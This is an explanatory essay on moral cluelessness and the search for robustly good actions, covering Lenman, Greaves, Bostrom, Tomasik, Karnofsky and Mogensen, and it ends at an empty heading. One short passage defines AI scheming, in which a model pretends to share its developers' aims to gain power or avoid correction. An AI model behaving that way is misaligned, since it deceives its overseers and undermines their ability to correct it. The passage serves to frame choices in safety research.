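# Robustly good actions under cluelessness, and their use in choosing AI safety work

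## What cluelessness is and why it led to a search for robustly good actions

In moral philosophy, cluelessness is being unable to say which of two actions has better total consequences, even in expectation. Suppose a donor is deciding whether to give $3,000 to a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions or to a group that campaigns for smaller nuclear arsenals. The nets will probably save the life of one child. That child will go on to work, vote and perhaps have children, and nobody can trace all the effects. Smaller arsenals would leave fewer weapons to fire in a war, but they could also make a war more likely. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that a country with fewer weapons is less able to retaliate, which can make striking first attractive. Both causes look good, but the donor cannot say which will do more good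 once every effect is counted, or even whether each will do good overall.

The words "in expectation" refer to expected value, the average of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a clinic is certain to save two lives, while a vaccine project has a 10 percent chance of saving 30 and otherwise saves nobody. The vaccine project's expected value is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0 = 3 lives, so it is better in expectation, although it will do worse than the clinic nine times in ten. The sign of an action's overall effect is positive if the action leaves the world better than a stated alternative would have, and negative if it leaves the world worse. A clueless person does not know the sign and cannot work out an expected value to use instead.

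The difficulty is most pressing for effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement of people who devote a good part of their money or working time to doing as much good as possible. They compare causes by cost-effectiveness, often using advice from charity evaluators such as GiveWell, so doubt about whether an action's effect is good or bad calls their whole project into question.

### Lenman's argument

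G. E. Moore raised the worry in 1903, but the present debate goes back to James Lenman's 2000 article "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends entirely on its consequences. Shiller quotes the article's central story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In southern Germany, around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, and on a whim he lets her live. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's victims are also victims of Richard's decision to spare her.

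In outline, and following a handout for an ethics course, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), the argument has these steps:

1. Many morally important actions change who is later born, and a great many trivial actions lead on to actions that do.
2. Such changes spread massively and in ways that nobody can follow, so the foreseeable consequences of an action are a tiny part of its actual ones.
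3. For a consequentialist, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
4. If consequentialism is true, then, it is nearly impossible to tell whether most important acts are right or wrong, and Hitler's starting the Holocaust is one of those acts.
5. There is no such doubt about Hitler, so consequentialism is false.

Most of the later discussion concerns the second step. Ancestry gives it some support. Hitler has on the order of 2^100 lines of descent going back to Angie's generation, far more than the number of people then alive, and Shiller concludes that most people of that time who have any twentieth-century descendants are ancestors of Hitler. Richard's choice was ordinary in this respect. Small acts can have such effects too. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few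 seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything the resulting child does, in place of what another child would have done, is then an effect of stopping.

One reply is that effects fade with time. Moore suggested this tentatively, and J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves finds it implausible, because the number of people whose existence depends on an act grows with each generation. Shiller defends a version of the idea for a world that contains genuine chance. If a deck is shuffled fairly, a card's starting position makes no difference to the odds of drawing it. Enough chance events between Richard and the twentieth century would work like a shuffle. Sparing Angie changed the probability that Hitler himself would be born, but perhaps hardly changed the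 probability that somebody just like him would be. The futures left open by two different actions would then resemble each other as two large random samples from one population do. Shiller acknowledges that it is unsettled whether the world contains chance of this kind. The argument also covers only routine acts, whose effects scatter, and not acts that push the future steadily in one direction.

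Another way is to suppose that the good and bad effects actually cancel out. Greaves answers this with the mathematics of random walks. If each later effect independently adds or subtracts one unit of value with equal probability, the average total after n effects is zero, but the average distance from zero grows with the square root of n. That distance is about 8 units after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. The unforeseen effects will almost certainly outweigh the benefit of one safe road crossing, so the chance that helping the old lady turns out for the best is roughly one half.

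### The reply from expected value

Greaves accepts all of that but denies that it is a problem for choosing, because people have to choose by expected value, and the unforeseeable effects of helping the old lady cancel in expectation. Suppose one possible effect is the rise of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. Let V be the value at stake, p the probability that helping would bring the dictator about and walking on would not, and q the probability of the reverse. The dictator's rise then contributes (p − q) × V to the difference in expected value between the two acts. Every story in which helping leads to the dictator is exactly as plausible as a matching story in which walking on does, so p equals q and the contribution is zero however large V is. The choice therefore depends on the old lady's safe crossing, which favours helping. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple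 cluelessness.

The step from "no more reason to believe the one than the other" to "p equals q" requires a principle of indifference, the rule that a person whose evidence is symmetrical between several possibilities must give them equal probability. Lenman rejected the principle, and much of the philosophy of probability supports him, because the principle leads to contradictions when people apply it without restriction. Suppose that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the colours of the covers. Red gets a probability of 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/5 if you divide them into red, green, blue, yellow and anything else.

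Greaves thinks the contradiction refutes only the unrestricted principle. Someone who knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides ought to give heads a probability of 1/2. Statisticians who analyse medical trials commonly start from a "flat" prior, which is a form of indifference, and a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Greaves concedes that she cannot state the correct restriction in general, but she thinks it is clear that mirror-image stories about old ladies and dictators satisfy it.

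Lenman also thought that, for a consequentialist, the reason to save a life must become extremely weak beside such enormous unseen stakes. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as his article, gives the natural reply that a life does not lose value because other lives are at stake elsewhere. MIT OpenCourseWare also lists this as a possible response. Lenman further called it sophistry to treat an expected value of zero that reflects total ignorance like one that reflects knowledge that nothing much will happen. According to the post, total ignorance is a reason for anguish and further investigation, but if there is nothing more to find out, it is no reason to choose differently. This seems right as long as the ignorance really is symmetrical.

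### Complex cluelessness

In the slides of a talk on cluelessness, Greaves puts the cost of saving a child under five with bednets at $3,000, or about $50 per year of healthy life, so each child saved gains about 60 healthy years. Charity evaluators' standard calculation counts only direct benefits like this. But saving children also changes the size of the population, at first through the child who survives, later through that child's own children, and also because families may have fewer children when fewer of them die. People disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. Foreign aid might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves, a concern Greaves takes from Emily Clough, and changes in wealth might raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Greaves considers it almost certain that these indirect effects together amount to more than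 60 healthy years, gained or lost, and suspects that nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall, even in expectation.

She calls this predicament complex cluelessness and gives three conditions for it: there are some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than the other's, there are some reasons to think the reverse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

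Indifference does not help in such a case. It applies to moving one's hand because, if moving it might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh, keeping it still might do so in just the same way. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetric in this way, because they appeal to different considerations. Both sets are inconclusive, but that does not oblige anyone to give each side 50 percent. In the notation above, p and q are now separate quantities with separate evidence behind them. If V is a million healthy years and the donor cannot tell whether p − q is 0.001 or −0.001, the indirect effects could be worth anything from 1,000 years gained to 1,000 years lost, compared with 60 years gained for the child.

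Yim doubts that simple cases can be separated from complex ones. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short discussion note, he returns to the example of the old lady. She may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, and children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism. Greaves herself considers the consequences of effective altruism complex. A case that seemed simple therefore turns out to be complex, and Yim concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

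Friederich notices a related weakness. Helping the old lady makes it more likely that one will befriend her or fall in love with her son, so the probabilities on the two sides are not exactly equal even in Greaves's model example. He therefore counts cluelessness as simple when there is no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either action would tend to be substantially better. Helping the old lady still counts as a simple case under this looser test, provided that Yim's chain of grandchildren is too speculative to count as a reason. But a very slight tendency, multiplied by a very large stake, can still outweigh the value of one safe crossing. The distinction between simple and complex cluelessness is probably best treated as one of degree. Yim's objection then somewhat weakens the idea that everyday acts are safe from the problem, but not the claim that donors face it.

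Friederich is more hopeful than Greaves about the donors. He separates effects by how much they depend on circumstances. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, with few exceptions, whereas a saved child becomes a brutal military leader only if countless other things happen in a particular way. He sets aside effects like the second as simple cluelessness, but thinks people can study effects that follow more reliably. On overpopulation, he points to the decades in which life expectancy rose and child mortality fell without the collapse that some writers had predicted. On local side effects, he cites GiveWell, which examined whether the nets breed insecticide resistance, distort the market for nets, cause unequal treatment within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and judged none of these likely to outweigh the benefit.

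This evidence narrows the donor's uncertainty about nets, but it covers only effects that show up within years or decades. Greaves's problem is about the total of all effects, and no field study measures what a bednet does to the risk of extinction. A commenter on the forum post adds that saving a child also affects farmed animals, wild animals and the climate, some perhaps for the better and some for the worse.

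Greaves leaves open how deep the problem goes. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children can meet all three of her conditions, and most people make such decisions without paralysis. So would-be donors may be more uneasy than they should be, or their unease may have a different source from the one she describes. She also allows that the orthodox answer may be correct, and that a rational person somehow settles on definite probabilities and acts on the resulting expected values. But if so, two donors with the same evidence may settle on different probabilities and reach opposite conclusions, with nothing to show that either has made a mistake.

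### What "robust" can mean

If the donor could find a robustly good action, one that is better than the alternatives however the disputed questions are answered, she would not need to answer them.

The same wish arises in work on artificial intelligence. Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. People choosing among alignment projects have to judge consequences that depend on systems nobody has built yet. For example, nobody knows whether advanced models will scheme, which means pretending to share their developers' aims in order to gain power or avoid correction later. Some projects are worth much more if models will do this.

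People use the word "robust" in different senses. Some call an action robust if it does better than the stated alternative in every plausible scenario. Friederich calls such actions "no regrets" actions, and finds it surprisingly hard to name any that would reduce existential risks, the threats to humanity's survival. Even drawing attention to a neglected danger can give ideas to someone who wants to do harm. Research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the earth by reflecting some sunlight, could weaken the resolve to cut emissions and leave the planet warmer than before.

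Others ask only that an action be good under every reasonable assignment of probabilities. They reason that evidence often doesn't single out one set of probabilities, so it may be better to use several (philosophers call these imprecise credences) and check whether one option has the higher expected value under all of them. This is easier than doing good in every scenario. Suppose an action gains 10 units in one scenario and loses 1 in another, and every reasonable estimate puts the probability of the favourable scenario between 30 and 70 percent. Its expected value is then between 2.3 and 6.7, so it is good under every reasonable assignment even though it does harm in one of the two scenarios.

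"Robust" can also describe an estimate that new evidence is unlikely to change. A bet that pays 3 on heads and costs 1 on tails has an expected value of 1 if the coin is fair. If the coin has already been tossed thousands of times, another toss will hardly change that estimate, though the bettor still loses half the time. Greaves uses the word in roughly this way when she calls the data on malaria cases averted by bednets reasonably robust. The estimate of how many deaths nets prevent may therefore be stable even though the judgment about their total effect is far from stable. Friederich warns that in complex cases, more evidence or more reflection can completely reverse the judgment.

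## The first proposals for actions that are good in every scenario, 2013 to 2022

Around 2013, several writers in the effective altruism movement began to look for ways to choose well without working out an action's full consequences. Most did not require an action to be better than the alternative in every scenario. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, wanted actions with good effects across a wide range of scenarios, and suggested promoting cooperation, democracy and philosophical reflection. The proposals rely on one or more of four mechanisms: repeating what succeeded in the past, trusting arguments with few steps, aiming at near-term events that have lasting effects, and helping wiser successors to decide.

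### Crucial considerations

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, uses the term "crucial consideration" for a fact or argument whose discovery would reverse a sensible plan. He imagines a hiker who is working out the best route and how much water to carry, then sees that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so refining the route is useless.

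Crucial considerations can come in a series, each reversing the conclusion of the one before. Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder. One of his examples is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. The technology could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, but it could also give terrorists new weapons of mass destruction. Somebody will develop it eventually, though, and it is better if responsible people do so first. If they are already ahead, extra money only leaves the world less time to prepare. But nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins, and a project that starts early will take longer because it has more to learn, so an early start would give the world more time to prepare. Advanced AI, however, might contain the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce those of AI, which is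 a reason to want AI first and oppose the funding. Yet open opposition would antagonise scientists whose help is worth more than any small delay a few critics could cause. Bostrom ends the example there, but he sees no reason to think that this consideration is the last.

Tomasik ran into a similar problem with seat belts, an example of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. In 2005 he told a friend that the unknown effects of safer seat belts cancel out, leaving only the prevented injuries to count. By 2013 he had thought of more effects. People who survive crashes go on to eat meat, over a thousand chickens each in a lifetime. Safer cars encourage driving, which leads to more parking lots and leaves less land where wild animals would live short, painful lives. More driving also worsens climate change and perhaps political instability. The verdict changed with each addition, so assuming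 that all other effects cancel gives an answer that depends on which effects one has already considered.

Bostrom thinks such reversals are a bigger problem for altruists than for people who want an ordinary good life. Billions of people have tried to live well and have learned from the results, but nobody has had any feedback on how an action affects the next billion years. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, also value outcomes in proportion to the number of people who benefit, whereas an ordinary person doesn't value raising a thousand children a thousand times as much as raising one. Remote and unfamiliar possibilities can therefore determine which action is best for a utilitarian.

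Tasomik also wondered whether people can use the considerations they have already found to predict those they have yet to find. In his example, a boy named Andrew sees people being stuck with needles at a blood drive and scores giving blood at −1. Andrew later learns that donations save lives (+3), becomes an environmentalist who worries about the resources that survivors consume (−5), starts to care about the animals that human activity kills (−2), decides that wild animals suffer so much that fewer of them would be better (+10), and notices that donating takes time (−1). These five discoveries average +1, but this is very weak evidence that the next will also favour donating, because the standard error, a measure of the average's uncertainty, is 2.6. With 100 discoveries of similar spread, it would be about 0.6. The method works better for an action such as starting fights with strangers,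 where nearly every consideration points the same way.

Magnus Vinding objected that the discoveries depend on one another in ways that are very hard to model, and that a person's whole value system may change along with them. Andrew's discoveries do depend on one another, since the +10 applies only if he has already begun to care about animals. Tomasik worried that later discoveries may be larger than earlier ones, because each reversal has to outweigh everything before it. If so, the average would not stabilize as more data came in.

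### Repeating what succeeded in the past

Tomasik asks what an effective altruist could have done in the year 1800. This person would have known almost nothing about modern economics, biology, computation or game theory, and would almost certainly have been wrong about which specific issue would matter most centuries later. But they might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions would help. Tomasik thinks promoting these may have been close to the best thing anyone could do in 1800, and may still be among the best options now. He credits Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, with a similar example about someone in 1500 who wants to help humanity build telephones.

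Beckstead (2013) argued in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path on which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. People can influence that path through broad or targeted interventions. A broad intervention relies on what Beckstead called "unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects" (quoted in *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum), while a targeted one aims at something more specific. For example, improving schools is broad, and designing a treaty against one kind of weapon is targeted. A common argument for broad interventions is that they seem to have the better historical record. According to the same page, several writers reached this argument independently at about the same time, and J. J. C. Smart had made the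 point decades earlier, using Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx as examples.

Beckstead (2013) discussed the choice in more detail in a July talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. The slides, as quoted by Tomasik, list four goals that look robustly good: improving people's coordination, capability, motives and information. Beckstead thought broad approaches looked more robustly good than targeted ones, but he left the choice open because a well-made targeted project might have an outsized return. The slides also mention that the broad approach has a drawback, since more capable and better-informed people can do more harm as well as more good.

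Tomasik therefore accepts only coordination and motives from the list. More information speeds up dangerous technologies along with the safety measures against them, and he thinks greater capability does so even more. He and Beckstead also disagreed about economic growth. Beckstead thought faster growth was very likely good, citing the economist Benjamin Friedman's argument that rising living standards encourage tolerance, fairness and democracy. He also pointed out that faster technological progress brings faster countermeasures. Tomasik granted the benefits but doubted that they outpace the risks that growth also accelerates. Bostrom said it was very difficult to tell whether economic growth is good or bad. All three were sympathetic to the broad approach, yet they could not agree on whether one of the broadest trends is good. This suggests that breadth alone does not determine whether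 an action is good or bad.

The example of 1800 supports Tomasik's conclusion if whatever made peace and reflection useful over the past two centuries will also govern what matters most from now on. Anthony DiGiovanni later rejected this assumption. Tomasik also judges the year 1800 by what has happened since, but the full effects of anything done then are still unknown. And the example is more convincing about goals than about the particular actions that serve them, because the altruist would have needed to turn "world peace" into a decision, such as whether to urge Britain to make terms with Bonaparte's France or to keep fighting it.

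Tomasik responds to the complaint that robustness is only risk aversion. He says that a person who just wanted to be sure of doing some good could play chess with residents of a home for the elderly. He recommends promoting wisdom and cooperation because he thinks their expected value is higher. On many specific issues, an action is about as likely to harm as to help, so its expected value is close to zero. This reply assumes that one can compare the expected values, which a clueless person cannot do.

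### Trusting short arguments and several perspectives

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Beware brittle arguments* (2013) that many of the reversals are weaker than they look. His example is economic growth, which often improves people's lives but might also increase meat consumption or accidents. Objections based on such side effects usually depend on several uncertain claims at once, and they single out a particular drawback while ignoring the general benefit. Christiano also thought that good developments tend to support one another, so the effect of any single change is closer to the average effect of progress.

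Arithmetic supports him up to a point. If an argument has five steps, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, compared with 70 percent for an argument with one such step. A short argument is also more likely to hold up if one's picture of the world turns out to be wrong, because it has fewer premises that can fail.

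But expected value also depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a project has a 70 percent chance of a direct benefit of 10 units, and a five-step argument gives a 17 percent chance that it causes a harm of 50. The expected harm of 8.5 units is larger than the expected benefit of 7. There may also be many long arguments for each short one. Preferring short arguments therefore works only if the long ones, taken together, are improbable enough to offset the size of the effects they describe, or if those effects roughly balance. Tomasik's seat belt example shows why such a balance is doubtful.

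Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed a different protection against fragile reasoning in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds a single model, puts a best guess into every part of it and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as a cost-effectiveness estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits each one's influence according to its reliability. Under cluster thinking, an argument for animal welfare that rests on guesswork gets no more weight if its conclusion is that the cause is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty than if its conclusion is 10 times.

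Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research toward settling space. In his example, a sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, once for overstated evidence and once for doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter of the original figure. The sequence thinker then cuts the space estimate successively by 95 percent for speculation, 75 percent for doubts about the organisation, 80 percent for unfavourable expert opinion and 95 percent for a poor track record, which leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine estimate, as it easily is when it counts the inhabitants of other planets. A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but chooses vaccines because the more reliable perspectives favour them.

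Karnofsky wants estimates to be robust, meaning stable, but estimates that depend on long chains of guesses rarely are. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of reviving it later. The case rests on ten propositions, each of which Hanson considers 50 to 80 percent likely. If one of them actually had a probability of 0.00001, the final estimate would be too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems combine several models, and that a drunk person who has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height should not act on it, however large the supposed benefit.

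Karnofsky's argument about unforeseen effects bears most directly on cluelessness. He expects most of the impact of a donation to come from factors that haven't occurred to him. He thinks common-sense morality and expert opinion often predict whether those factors will help or harm, since breaking ordinary moral rules tends to have unexpectedly bad results. If he is right, a donor can know something about whether an action does more good than harm without listing its consequences. This requires that common-sense morality and expert opinion also predict the effects nobody has observed. People can check an expert's record on vaccines, but not on the effects of vaccines over a thousand years.

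Readers raised several objections in the comments. Robert Wiblin imagined a cluster thinker who believes the solar system is all that exists and gives the space charity the highest possible score for scale. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger, but the thinker's decision doesn't change because the score was already at its maximum. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often, but that it fails in the cases where the most is at stake. Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might rationally leave the decision unchanged, and he denied that cluster thinking gives up expected value for a better typical result.

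Beckstead raised a related problem. Several well-founded reasons for an action, such as that refusing would be rude or would break company policy, should not outvote a speculative argument that the action could cause a nuclear meltdown. He also tested the mathematics in a companion page to the GiveWell post, where Karnofsky weighted each model's estimate by one over the square of its uncertainty. If one model puts the value of a bet at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another puts it at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100, the formula gives

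(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089.

Beckstead thought the second model should dominate, because it implies the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. Helen Toner asked how to distinguish someone who is weighing many perspectives from someone who produces a new reason whenever an old one fails. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes one for the other.

The meltdown case seems the most damaging, since avoiding rare and terrible side effects is a large part of what a clueless person wants. Karnofsky himself advised using sequence thinking to find and explore ideas and cluster thinking to choose between them. People who followed this advice would find the meltdown argument and have a reason to investigate it, but they would not know what to do if they had to decide before they finished investigating.

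### Aiming at events with lasting effects

Another approach is to set aside most effects, which are too complex to trace, and concentrate on a few that are large, could come soon and would be hard to undo. Bostrom places humanity in an unstable middle region of technological capacity. Humanity may fall below this region and go extinct, or rise above it, settle space and perhaps continue for an extremely long time. He calls such lasting conditions attractor states. From this he derives a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. In practice, this mostly means reducing existential risk.

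In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use a similar strategy to argue that effects on the far future are the most important factor in how we should act. If an altruist can change the probability of an event, such as human extinction, that would fix the course of everything afterwards, she needs to forecast only the period before the event, not the next million years. She also needs to know which result is better and that it will last.

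The value of reaching a good state depends greatly on how long it lasts. If the world has a constant probability r of leaving a state in each century, it stays there for 1/r centuries on average. A good state with a 10 percent risk of ending each century lasts about 1,000 years, and one with a 0.1 percent risk lasts about 100,000. If each century in the state is equally good, the same small increase in the chance of reaching it is worth 100 times as much in the second case.

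In *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves considers the most serious objection to be the empirical one that people may not be able to affect the course of the very far future at all. Tarsney says in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that there is essentially no evidence that people can make interesting and accurate predictions more than a century ahead, and that even forecasts of society a few years ahead are not very good. Lasting events reduce the amount of prediction needed, but a person still has to foresee how her intervention will affect the event.

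Critics also object that the strategy is fanatical, meaning that it lets tiny probabilities of enormous value override everything else. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion future lives has the same expected value as certainly saving a million people. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill reply that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences of its own, and that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough for the problem to arise. Neither reply helps when an intervention could make extinction either more or less likely and nobody can say which effect is greater, because the size of the future makes the possible harm as large as the possible benefit.

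Bostrom tried to find out how often we can know whether an action does more good than harm. He looked for what he called signposts, quantities that we can recognise from a distance and be fairly sure we want more or less of. "Maximise expected value" fails as a signpost because, although it is certainly the right direction, it doesn't help with particular choices, and "maximise the number of people in this room" fails because it is easy to follow but has no clear value. He tentatively favoured slower progress in computer hardware, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and faster progress on keeping advanced AI under control. He also tentatively favoured international peace and the growth of effective altruism. He could not decide whether preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes is good, because a small disaster might lead people to build defences against a larger one. He suggested that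 even a secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department might make the world worse in expectation by slightly speeding up AI.

Bostrom acknowledges that maxipok has exceptions. If some possible futures are far worse than extinction, it could be right to accept a little more extinction risk to avoid them. Milan Griffes, who wrote a series of posts on cluelessness for the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that reducing existential risk suffers less from cluelessness than counting lives saved, because it gives every project the same clear measure. But he noted that people may still be unable to tell how a project scores. For example, public work on solar geoengineering might produce an international agreement, or it might alert a government willing to try geoengineering alone. Griffes suspected that effective altruists would have to revise their priorities radically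 in favour of activities that hold up under both moral and empirical uncertainty.

### Building capacity for wiser successors

If the present generation cannot answer the hard questions, it can try to leave them to later people better placed to answer them. Tomasik compares today's altruists to Socrates trying to work out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates could not have made direct progress, but he could have encouraged people to think about difficult subjects, and their successors eventually built the physics that answered the question. In his slides, Beckstead compares solving future people's problems for them to trying to help a foreign country that nobody has recently visited or spoken to.

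Part of the benefit is option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain or lose 10 units, so starting it now has an expected value of zero. If successors can find out which it is and go ahead only when it is good, waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 units, minus any loss from delay. If they judge wrongly with probability e, the value falls to 5 − 10e. Waiting is then worth 3 units if they are right 80 percent of the time, and nothing if they are right half the time. If they reliably want the opposite of what the present generation wants, e is 1 and waiting leads to an expected loss of 5 units.

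Tomasik considers that last possibility the main danger. He expects the future to be intelligent, because competition favours intelligence, but those living in it might not care about what people care about now. He therefore calls for "more wisdom" rather than just more intelligence, and for passing on present values in broad outline without fixing them permanently. The problem is harder for negative utilitarians, who give overriding importance to reducing suffering, because a wiser majority might still spread life, and suffering with it, through space. Tomasik still expects them to gain from a wiser future, because reflective people would be more likely to sympathise with their concern or at least see the advantage of a compromise. This is his judgement of what is likely, and a negative utilitarian could reasonably find it too optimistic.

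Bostrom ends with a list of partial remedies for undiscovered crucial considerations, several of which preserve options or build capacity:

- Avoid acting hastily, especially in ways that cannot be reversed.
- Invest in analysis that might find the missing considerations.
- Change one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to demand, since another may soon follow.
- Allow for uncertainty between moral theories, for instance by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability.
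- Give more weight to near-term and personal aims while one's altruistic reasoning remains unstable.
- Develop civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely.

He uses "capacity" to mean mainly the disposition to use power well. The best future would need a lot of technology, insight and coordination, but it might be safer if insight and coordination came first. This answers part of Tomasik's complaint about Beckstead's list, because it separates wisdom from the knowledge and wealth that also help people do harm. The two are harder to separate in practice, since a university or research grant usually supports both.

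By 2022 William MacAskill was giving similar advice: take actions that are good across a wide range of scenarios, keep options open and learn more. The essay *How to make the future better* suggests keeping options open in space by delaying widespread extraction and settlement. A country or company that seized the resources of the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority, and the way people divide up resources beyond it could shape the future for a very long time. Delay has option value because settlement would be hard to reverse, but it has to bind everybody, because otherwise the least cautious would make the decision.

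Waiting can also mean losing an opportunity. Beckstead pointed out in his slides that sometimes only the present generation can work on a problem, such as the effect of climate change on people who will be alive in 100 years, though he thought this was less clear for risks from future technology. Tomasik agreed that people can "go too meta" and spend too much effort preparing for action. He wanted people to spread concern for wild animal suffering without waiting for society to catch up, partly because such concrete work also teaches others to think about the larger question.

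Griffes suspected that people would remain clueless to an important extent despite their best efforts to investigate. Bostrom had more faith in research, but he called his preference for building capacity only a reasonable guess and acknowledged that a further crucial consideration could prove it wrong.

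## Choosing without a single probability: imprecise credences and robust decision rules

Bostrom, Karnofsky and Tomasik distrusted long chains of reasoning but still expected a careful person to reach a best estimate of what an action is worth. Other writers have asked how to choose when the evidence supports no single estimate. Philosophers have mostly worked with sets of probabilities, while policy analysts have tested plans against many simulated futures.

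### Imprecise credences and maximality

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. Standard decision theory requires an exact credence in every claim that bears on a choice. That seems reasonable for a coin toss, but it is hard to know what credence to give the claim that saving children from malaria will raise the risk of human extinction. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that an exact number would hide how weak the evidence is. He borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where their evidence is too poor to justify exact ones.

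Someone in this position may have imprecise credences. She has a set of probability functions, which philosophers call her representor, instead of a single function that gives an exact number to every claim. Her confidence in a claim H is the set of values that Pr(H) takes across all the functions Pr in her representor. These values might run from 0.3 to 0.7, with none standing out as her real opinion. Within each function, the probabilities of H and its denial add up to 1, so a function that gives H a probability of 0.3 gives its denial 0.7. She is therefore still certain that one of the two is true, however unsure she is of each.

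In the earlier bednet example, the nets gain 60 healthy years directly, and p − q is the amount by which they raise the chance of gaining a million more. Suppose the alternative is an ordinary charity that gains no healthy years directly. Three of the functions in the donor's representor might be these:

| Value of p − q | Indirect effect of choosing nets (healthy years) | Total advantage of nets (healthy years) |
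|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +1,000 | +1,060 |
| 0 | 0 | +60 |
| −0.001 | −1,000 | −940 |

The donor can't maximise expected value, because the nets have three different expected values and she has no reason to pick one row. Mogensen therefore considers maximality, which excludes an option B only if there is a single alternative A such that EV_Pr(A) > EV_Pr(B) for every probability function Pr in the representor R. The nets have the higher expected value in two rows and the lower in the third, so maximality excludes neither charity and she may give to either.

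### Bednets and wishes

Mogensen applies the rule to two real charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bednets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen thinks Singer should have added "all else being equal".

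All else may not be equal, because the remote future dominates the calculation. Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that figure, changing the probability of extinction by 1 in 10^16 matters as much as the child's life. Bednets could plausibly change the probability by more than that in either direction. The evidence on the indirect effects Greaves listed is mixed. Findings differ on how far births fall when fewer children die, and a larger population may produce more inventions as well as more strain on the environment. Economists also disagree about whether less malaria speeds up economic growth.

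Mogensen concludes that a rational person's representor should include at least one probability function under which Make-A-Wish has higher expected value than the Against Malaria Foundation. If so, a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either charity to the other.

The argument depends on how wide the representor is. If p − q ran only from −0.00005 to 0.001 in the example above, the nets would be better by between 10 and 1,060 healthy years, and maximality would favour them. Mogensen admits that he can't prove the range must be wider, because philosophers have no accepted theory of how evidence fixes a representor. Roger White suggested that a person's credences should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce replied with the example of a coin drawn at random from an urn that contains, for every biased coin, another with the opposite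 bias. The drawn coin could have any bias, yet the right credence in heads is exactly one half. Mogensen relies on the intuition that the evidence about bednets is nothing like this symmetrical urn, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. That seems fair for the effects on extinction, where nobody has offered a reason for such a narrow range.

He expects the same result for the other charities GiveWell recommends. He also doubts that maximality would oblige anyone to fund work to prevent extinction, since there is no good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims. Still, he is inclined to believe that effective altruists have their priorities right. He says he can't find a decision theory that supports those priorities, takes the long-term future seriously and does not downplay the uncertainty.

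### Why a small improvement does not help

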